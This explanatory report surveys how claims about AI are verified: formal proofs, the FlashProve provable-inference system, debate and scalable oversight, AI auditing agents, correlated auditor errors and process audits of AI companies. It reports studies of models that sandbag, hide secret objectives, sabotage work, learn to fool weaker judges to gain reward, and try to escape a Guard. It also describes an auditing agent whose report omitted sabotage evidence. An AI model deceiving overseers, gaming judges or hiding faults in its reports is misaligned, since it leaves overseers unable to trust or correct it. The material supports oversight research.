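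Some results can be checked without a proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, is a nonzero constant, then polynomials can also reverse the map. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can calculate the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map cannot be reversed. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

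The matrix result is a more impressive example of verification because it includes a claim that something does not exist. It covers every possible method of multiplying matrices, including those nobody has thought of. A single proof can rule out infinitely many cases when axioms define everything the claim covers. Nuclear inspectors cannot rule out secret plants this way, because no set of axioms defines what a country contains.

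### What mathematicians still have to judge

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's main mathematical library defines any number divided by zero as zero. An AI company might try to prove that its model fails fewer than one test in a thousand, defining the failure rate as failures divided by tests. It could prove the claim for a model it had never tested, because zero failures divided by zero tests would equal zero.

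The question is much harder for quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the million-dollar Millennium Prize problem, which is to prove that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. To state "exists" in Lean, someone has to choose axioms for a quantum field theory and then define which of the theories satisfying them are Yang–Mills theories.

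In July 2025 an amateur offered the Lean community a proof of the whole problem. *New Member* (Washburn, 2025) described 9,250 lines of code with no gaps and no added axioms, built on Washburn's own framework, "Recognition Science". Even if Lean accepts every line, a physicist would still have to read the definitions to check whether the theorem is about the object Jaffe and Witten asked about.

Specialists had begun to supply definitions that others could reuse. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) wrote a standard set of axioms in Lean and proved that a free theory, in which particles do not interact, satisfies them. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that Yang–Mills theory exists, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*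 that the mass gap was still open late that month.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof. A proof checker could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

A similar dispute surrounded OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's model proved that the equations can "blow up", or predict an infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* found that the published result was narrower than the announcement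 suggested. Lean had certified the proof, so the reasoning was sound, but someone who relied on the announcement would have been wrong about what the proof showed.

Mathematicians can also accept a theorem without learning why it is true. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, the submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had 1,665 in November.

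The video makes a named person answerable for the paper, but it is a weak test of understanding, since an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a stricter proposal from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and to test how well the candidate understands them. An interviewer, unlike someone watching a video, can ask follow-up questions. Testing understanding this way takes far more time than running Lean, and it is the part of the work that has not become faster.

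### How FlashProve shows which model replied

Cryptographers use the same difference between producing and checking to prove what a computer did. A customer who pays for a leading AI model cannot tell from the reply whether the provider used a cheaper one. The model a company submits to an auditor for testing may also not be the one it later serves to the public.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that addresses both problems. The provider first commits to a model by publishing a short fingerprint of its weights, much like those that chips would record in Shavit's scheme. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint. The provider then answers requests as usual. Afterwards, separate hardware repeats the calculation behind a reply and produces a proof that the calculation used the committed weights, followed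 the model's rules and led to that output. The customer checks the proof against the fingerprint, the input and the output. The proof hides the weights and the intermediate values, but not the model's general design.

The customer can check billions of operations quickly for much the same reason that Freivalds's check is fast. The software rewrites the calculation as claims about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so if a provider substitutes a false polynomial, comparing it with the true one at a random point from a very large range will almost certainly expose it. Yang Liang reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026) that each proof involves about 2,000 rounds of sumcheck, a technique that reduces a claim about a huge sum to a check at one random point.

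In a live exchange, the customer would pick the random points after the provider had committed to its figures. FlashProve avoids the exchange by calculating the points from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, so the provider can't choose them. Sun Xiaowen (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”*, reports that the system aims for 128-bit security, so a forger would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a 39-digit number.

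Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The table combines figures from the technical report as given by Sun, Razzaq (2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*) and Pogorelec (2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A token is the fragment of text that a model reads or writes in one step.

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
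| Equipment for proving | One Nvidia H100 chip, 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory |
| Preparation | About 39 minutes, which covers roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed | About 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests, or 17.6 one request at a time |
| Cost | 72 times the ordinary chip time, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
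| Longest text | 1,024 tokens, including the prompt |
| Choice of words | Only the highest-scoring token at each step |

The speed of 110 tokens a second overstates how fast FlashProve checks output, because it counts every token in the request. Sun explains that each proof in the main test checked only one output token, the first after the prompt. A batch of 24 requests took about 223 seconds, so FlashProve verified one output token roughly every nine seconds. In another test, it checked every token of the reply in about the same time, or about 39 tokens a second.

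It is still a large advance. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best proofs of this type as thousands of times slower than running the model. According to Sun, an earlier open-source system, VerInf, needed about 14 hours to prove a 1,000-token calculation on the same Llama model and nearly 18 hours to check the proof, although VerInf ran on different hardware.

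The restrictions rule out most commercial use for now. The limit of 1,024 tokens is about 750 English words. FlashProve covers only the model's top choice for each word, but chat services usually choose at random among likely words. It also uses a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. A provider that runs the usual version may get slightly different results, so an honest provider's reply could fail the check. The length limit may be the easiest to relax. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system, announced in August by the company Attestable, that handles about 16,000 tokens on a smaller model.

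A provider would not have to prove every reply. Proving one in a thousand would add less than 10% to the chip time. The customer already has the reply, so the provider cannot change it after learning that someone wants a proof. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of requests, an auditor who demanded proofs for 299 random replies would have a 95% chance of catching it, by the same arithmetic that financial auditors use for payments. But the proof arrives after the reply, so if an intruder has tampered with the server, the customer may receive a harmful reply and learn of the substitution too late.

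### Who checks the checker

A bug in the software that creates the proofs could leak a provider's secrets, but it should not make a customer accept a false claim, because the customer relies only on the verifier. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, a fast one for daily use and a slow one written in Lean. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove that the slow one accepts only claims that the protocol's security theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. But the team does not guarantee that the research paper, the Lean version and the fast code all describe the same protocol, so people have to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the fast code.

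Yang Liang reports that Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the published files, close to 400 MB, and that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, including the writing and the code. Reviewers would struggle to read these proofs, but Lean's kernel can check them, so reviewers can spend their time on the much shorter statements. They still have to read the statements correctly, because the kernel will not detect a misreading.

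### Which model ran, and whether it behaved well

Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) points out that proving which model gave an answer does not prove that the answer is true. Such a proof also does not show that the model was trying to answer correctly. Cedar, the sandbagging model that the blue team cleared in phase one, could have had a valid proof of this kind attached to every answer it deliberately got wrong.

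People could easily read too much into a proof, as Anthropic's suggested uses show. Sun describes one in which a provider proves that a model spent at least a million tokens searching a piece of code for security flaws and found none. This would be good evidence of effort, but how much it lowers the chance of a flaw depends on the model's miss rate, which the proof does not measure. Another suggested use is to show regulators that a company's chips are answering requests and not training a stronger model. This would help with the limits on compute discussed earlier, but the company could still be training a stronger model on other chips.

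The proof is most useful alongside a good evaluation. An evaluator who has tested a model for months could publish the fingerprint of the version tested, and customers could confirm they are getting that version. Currently, auditors have to take the company's word for this. The proof would show that the evaluator's findings apply to the public product, but it would not correct any mistakes in them.

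### Whether anyone can state safety as a theorem

Some researchers want to go further and prove that a system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (2024), proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is correct, the AI meets the specification or at least keeps the chance of an unacceptable outcome below some bound. A more capable AI could do the hard work of finding this proof, and a simple program could check it.

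Engineers can already produce computer-checked proofs about narrow AI systems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that within set ranges of distance and speed, a network never gives an all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The researchers could write the dangerous situation as a set of inequalities because the networks' inputs were quantities such as distance and speed.

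AI has greatly increased the amount of software that people can verify. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified the messaging service Signal's protocol with six million lines of Lean. Ganglani stresses that the verification did not prove Signal has no bugs. A proof about a protocol does not cover a stolen phone, for example.

"The model never deceives its user" is much harder to state formally than either example. A developer could train a second model to recognise deception and prove that it never flags the first, but the theorem would show only that the second model does not classify the first model's outputs as deceptive. Harm also depends on circumstances that do not appear in the text. The same program may be used to test a company's security or to break into its systems, depending on who runs it.

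Andrew Dickson made the broadest objection in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A proof applies to a mathematical model, and nobody can model the physical world closely enough to guarantee what an AI will do in it. Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, are among the hardest to model. A proof that a molecule is harmless would need a model of human biology that does not exist.

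Supporters of guaranteed safety can reply that a world model can be inexact if its builders leave a wide margin for what they don't know, as bridge engineers do, and confine the AI to actions that stay within that margin. This works for a system with a narrow job. For example, an operator could prove that an AI running a chemical plant never opens a valve when the pressure is above a certain limit, assuming the sensors work. But for a general assistant that writes code and advises millions of people, a margin wide enough to cover everything unknown would probably forbid most of what makes it useful.

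The completeness problem also arises here, because a verifier would check every listed harm but miss any that nobody had listed, as inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared sites. The list is short for a valve, but people writing one for a general assistant could not foresee everything the assistant might do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is instead trying to explain why neural networks behave as they do. In an August 2026 talk, *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano (2026) presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Such explanations could help auditors anticipate behaviour that nobody had thought to specify. Christiano argued that finding them for complex behaviour in neural networks would be a major advance in alignment, but the work so far is preliminary and deals with simple computational systems.

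## Using AI systems as auditors

Most claims about how an AI model behaves have no proof that a simple program could check, so someone has to read what the model did and judge it. People can't keep up with the volume, and on hard tasks they may not understand what they read. Many researchers therefore want AI systems to do the auditing, although someone then has to check the AI auditor. An AI auditor can hold hundreds of conversations with a suspect model at once. Researchers can also run it on the same auditing game repeatedly, which they can't do with a human team.

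### Debate before a weaker judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a weaker overseer supervise a stronger system. The best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, decides which answer is right. Developers can train the systems to win these debates.

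An honest debater should have an advantage if lies are harder to defend than to refute. Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The judge asks each debater for the totals of the first 500 numbers and the last 500. If the debaters disagree about the whole sum, they must disagree about at least one half, so the judge splits that half in two and asks again. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to find the error behind the wrong total.

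Most arguments don't divide so neatly. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that the opponent has no practical way to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater may also learn to exploit the judge's biases, or the two debaters may cooperate to deceive the judge.

### How success depends on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much stronger a system can be before its overseer fails. They had models play four games, each between a "Guard", who oversees, and a "Houdini", who tries to get past the Guard. They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

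1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *G* and *H* are the two players' ratings in that game. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a 400-point deficit gives it a 1 in 11 chance.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The researchers compared these ratings with the game ratings to estimate how much each side gains from being more capable overall.

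They then calculated what would happen in a chain, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every link has to hold, so three links that each hold 80% of the time give a 51% chance of success. The table shows the results for a final system 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of links for each game.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
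|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group of villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that the Houdini hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate scores highest mainly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better on the main set of debate questions, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. But stronger attackers gained mostly by writing flawed programs that still ran properly, and they were no better at hiding the flaws.

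The percentages are extrapolations from lines fitted to simple games between models that newer ones have since surpassed. The models were also only role-playing a villain. The results are therefore a better guide to which tasks favour the overseer than to the chance of controlling a real system.

### Debate experiments in 2026

Newer experiments suggest that debate helps only some judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help them.

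The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The paper's title overstates the contrast with people, because these two models already answered most questions correctly and had less room to improve. Panels of AI judges failed more clearly. Weighting votes by confidence raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but Carro and colleagues found no way of combining AI judges that significantly improved accuracy, regardless of how many they added.

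In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer one explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer and another criticised it. In three pairings, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong answer. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate. With only five pairings tested, the explanation is plausible but not established.

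Developers could also use debate during training, where a model has thousands of chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, acting as judge, approved its answer (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers for being correct.

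The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long critiques. In early trials it won almost every case this way, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They could measure these effects because mathematics problems have known answers. Developers would most want to use debate on tasks without known answers, where it would be much harder to notice that a critic had learned to fool the judge.

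*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight methods in production.

### Auditing agents and planted flaws

AI auditors that investigate a model directly are already in use. In 2025 Anthropic described three agents and tested them on models with planted flaws. The first agent investigated a model that had a secret objective and that human teams had audited earlier. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early theory. Pooling the findings of many copies raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about as often, so the extra copies added less than their number suggests. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result.

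A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour named by researchers, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that the second and third agents struggled with subtle behaviours, such as deliberately doing poor research, and with behaviours that were hard to provoke, both of which are among the flaws an auditor would most want to find.

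Later results are no more reassuring. The best AI investigator in AuditBench, described earlier, had a 58% success rate, but Sheshadri and colleagues let it submit ten guesses and gave it credit if any was right. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the score does not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

How often the investigator found each behaviour also depended on its tools. With ordinary chat, it identified a planted behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from another auditing program, it found the deference in 41 runs and the animal welfare behaviour in only 37.

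An AI auditor can also find evidence of sabotage and leave it out of its final report. In the audit in which an Anthropic researcher caught three sabotaging models, the auditing agent working alone exposed only one. Treutlein and colleagues explain that the agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and that its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But its report omitted the evidence against the other two models, and their average scores looked normal. The researcher caught those two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. The test was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the harmless models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases.

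### When auditors miss the same faults

If one AI auditor misses too much, the obvious remedy is to add more. Suppose three auditors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.2³ of the time, or 0.8%. Now suppose half of each auditor's misses have a shared cause, such as a gap in training data that all three learned from. Write *q* for the miss rate and *ρ* for the shared portion. The chance that all three miss is then

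*ρq* + (1 − *ρ*)*q*³ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 10.4%

This is 13 times the rate for independent auditors, and adding more auditors barely reduces it.

| Auditors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Real AI judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number was less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, nine judges with that correlation provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0%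 of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

The sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with that majority. But a different task, choosing the better of two answers, gave a similar result of 2.0 independent votes.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes.

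Choosing an auditor from a different developer may help only slightly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared 15 models by reading their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under a second method of reading the activity. How often both models miss a false claim depends on how often each is wrong as well as on how similar they are, so an accurate auditor from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another.

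### Grading an auditor's independence

Accountants usually treat an auditor as either independent or not, and judge this by money and personal ties. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) proposes grading independence on three scales, each from 0 to 3, and giving the audit as a whole the lowest of the three grades.

| Scale | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
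|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor |
| What technology the auditor shares with the system | The same model family, tools and safeguards | No shared AI components, and fixed checks that anyone can repeat |
| Who could have altered the evidence | The system itself, because it wrote the report | Nobody without detection, because protected hardware or a cryptographic proof backs the records |

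In one example, a company uses an AI agent to match invoices with orders. Its internal audit team checks the work with a second agent from the same model family and relies on the AI provider's logs. The grades are 1 for control, 0 for technology and 1 for evidence, so the audit gets 0 overall. An outside firm that used another developer's model, fixed matching rules and tamper-evident records would get 2.

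Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated what share of faults each kind of audit would catch, using a formula that engineers apply to shared failures in backup safety systems. They estimated that the internal audit would find and report 5.9% of the visible faults that the first agent missed, or none if someone had rewritten the logs. But the 5.9% depends on values they assumed, and other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. They say readers should not treat their numbers as detection rates for any real system.

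They also admit that the calculation ignores false alarms and any checking by the human auditors, and that the overall grade hides large differences. Two audits can both get a 1 even though, in the calculation, one catches about half of the hardest type of fault and the other catches none. They add that an independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions.

A replication by Taiko Toeda found a subtler weakness, which also affects the three-auditor example above. How often two auditors miss the same fault does not determine how often ten will. The 10% floor in the table assumes that there are some faults no auditor can catch. If faults instead range smoothly from easy to hard, two auditors could still both miss 12% of them, but ten would all miss only about 3.4% (using the beta distribution, a standard model for this). Researchers would have to test panels of at least three auditors to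 tell these cases apart.

### Who checks the checker

If an AI auditor needs checking, so does whatever checks it, as O'Neill argued about human safeguards. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that these checks can fail even if no AI tries to deceive anyone, because people and AI systems may overlook the same errors in safety research and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe.

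One response is to use auditors that differ from each other. Different AI models may not differ enough, but people and AI systems sometimes do. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a test of AI agents whose official solution dropped two samples, though the test never told the agents to drop them. Human experts missed this, but all five AI auditors caught it. In the saboteur audit, a person recovered evidence that the AI had lost. However, people remain a useful second check only while they can follow the evidence.

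Another reply is to test the AI auditors on planted faults, as Anthropic did. This measures how often they miss faults, a figure that most human auditors lack. The measurement applies to real faults only if they resemble the planted ones, and researchers can't plant a type of fault that nobody has thought of. The test also requires someone who knows the right answers.

Wang proves that no method of judging a model without the true answers can guarantee a good estimate of its calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) in the worst case. Suppose a model is 100% confident in everything it says. Its calibration error is 0 if all its answers are right and 1 if they are all wrong. In the proof, a judge without the true answers has the same information in both cases and must give the same estimate, so it will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. Adding more judges or more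 questions does not help.

The worst case is odd, though, because it allows every true answer to change while everything the judge knows stays the same. A real judge has learned a lot about the world and will usually notice if a model gets the capital of France wrong. An auditor can measure the judge's reliability on a sample of questions with known answers, then use the judge on similar questions. The theorem is a more serious warning about questions beyond anything people can check, because nobody can measure the judge's reliability on them.

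Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that an AI judge no more capable than the model it grades can reduce the number of true answers needed for grading by at most half.

Auditors can detect some errors without knowing the correct answers by looking for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models say yes to both questions, this proves that they share an error. But the method can't prove that auditors share no errors, because it can't distinguish two models that are consistently wrong from two that are right.

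The most secure approach is to end the chain of AI auditors with a check simple enough for people to understand completely, like the one Lean uses for proofs. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to conversations. A person accepts a model's answer only if it passes set checks, each with a known limit on the chance that a false claim gets through. This works only for claims that people can break into such checks, and much of what they want to know about a model's character can't be broken down this way.

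An untrusted auditor can be useful when it finds a problem, because it can provide evidence that is simple to check, such as an input that makes a faulty program fail or a transcript of sabotage. When it reports no problems, it has no such evidence to offer, so people who rely on the report need to know how often the auditor misses problems.

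## Auditing the company instead of the model

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can seldom tell how often the same audit would have missed a fault. The auditor can instead examine the company that made the model, asking how its staff chose the training data, whether they ran the tests they had promised, who can copy the weights and who approved the release. This is a process audit, an audit of how an organisation works and controls itself. Financial auditors did something similar when they began testing clients' internal controls because they could not read every entry.

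Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. An auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of the release, read the results, and find out who signed them off. The auditor can then tell whether the company kept its promise, but not whether the model would help someone build a weapon, because the test may have missed that ability. The company's conduct is easier to check than the model's abilities, but people care about the abilities, so the value of a process audit depends on how closely the two are connected.

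### Why one model is too little to audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the company's risks. A developer runs many systems, including research models, versions customised for particular clients, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the flagship product may be looking at the one that behaves best. The company can also make an audit out of date without changing the model, by connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter.

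Parts that are safe on their own don't always make a safe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out piece by piece inside a larger automated system. A company can also protect its public service while leaving the model's weights exposed on an internal server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together, because each can expose problems in the others. If the company cannot account for some of its computation, for example, it may have trained a model that it did not disclose. Auditors would still test the models' behaviour directly, in addition to auditing the company's processes.

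### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs are their own rough estimates, and when they set dates for the top two levels, they assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Expected to be possible |
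|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of the main systems for months, samples of training logs, records of incidents and computation, and staff interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
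| 3, high | White-box access to every model, the training data, and any decision or document, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records from the hardware upwards and surprise inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

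A level 1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such testing would miss any ability that takes skill to draw out, and any system the company kept back. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether staff reported them honestly, and checks that the model under audit is the one the public uses. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run.

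Level 2 auditors are also supposed to investigate sandbagging. The blue team in the sandbagging game had the full weights, which is more than level 2 requires, and still classified at most two of five models correctly. A level 2 report could describe what the auditors tried but could not give readers much confidence that a model was not sandbagging.

The top two levels cannot currently be reached, partly for technical reasons. To confirm that a company has no secret models, an auditor needs an unforgeable record of all the company's computation. Brundage and colleagues call such accounting technically challenging, and Shavit's training transcripts, which could provide the record, had no guarantee against forgery. Engineers have built secure environments where an auditor can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the tests, but so far they have tried these only on small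 systems outside commercial use.

The necessary institutions are missing too. Level 3 needs several accredited auditors who stay for years, funding from outside the audited company, and an oversight body that can inspect the audit. Level 4 adds rewards for whistleblowers, several audit teams with no ties to each other, and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. Brundage and colleagues designed Level 4 with arms control in mind, in case the United States and China someday want to verify each other's AI safety standards.

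Money looks like a smaller obstacle. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit in 2000, several times the estimated yearly cost of the highest level.

The proposal addresses two familiar weaknesses of audits. Findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed, so a company could not advertise a clean report on a model it had since altered. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors are already allowed to.

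Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors in the United States. The new body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could end an auditor's career by revoking accreditation. The PCAOB's record shows that such a body can raise standards, but also that outsiders may struggle to tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become more lenient.

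### Certificates and internal auditors

Companies can already have their processes certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for managing an organisation's AI work. A certifier confirms that the company has a policy, assesses risks, gives named people responsibility, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The company decides which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and must justify any it leaves out. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for a model.

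*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. A certificate is good evidence that a company has a system for handling risks, but little evidence of whether the system handles them well, since two certified companies could accept very different levels of danger.

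Internal auditors can see more than external auditors because they work for the company all year, know which projects exist, and can follow a problem from one team to the next. In large banks they usually report to a committee of the board, so that the executives whose work they examine cannot suppress the findings. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, has argued that leading AI developers need internal auditors for similar reasons.

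The weakness of internal auditors is that the company pays their salaries and decides their promotions. Enron got Carl Bass, an outside auditor, taken off its audit, and a company can sideline its own employee more easily than that. Internal audit works best as a source of evidence for outsiders, who can check part of it and ask why certain problems never reached the board.

### An oral examination for engineers

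All these audits assume that somebody at the company understands what it is building, which is becoming less certain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each reported that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. Under its definition, a person supervises the work and approves the result but does not have to understand it.

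A signature approving a change means little if nobody understands the change, and an auditor who checks only for signatures will miss the problem. Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", which directly tests whether people understand the change.

The auditor first chooses a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have done the work, but whoever directed them and accepted the result is accountable for all of it. The auditor studies the code, design and results without telling the people responsible, then calls them to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to prepare.

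The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The engineers explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use software to find and display their work, but they may not ask an AI system for answers. The auditor follows up on anything that sounds rehearsed. The auditor is judging whether the engineers understood the work when they approved it, so the engineers have to disclose anything they learned afterwards.

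To pass, the team must have at least one member who can answer each question about the design, the code and the process, though different members can answer different questions. At least one member must also have thought carefully about the findings. If the team has a gap in a minor area, it passes on the condition that it fixes the gap by a deadline, but it fails if it has a serious gap in an important area.

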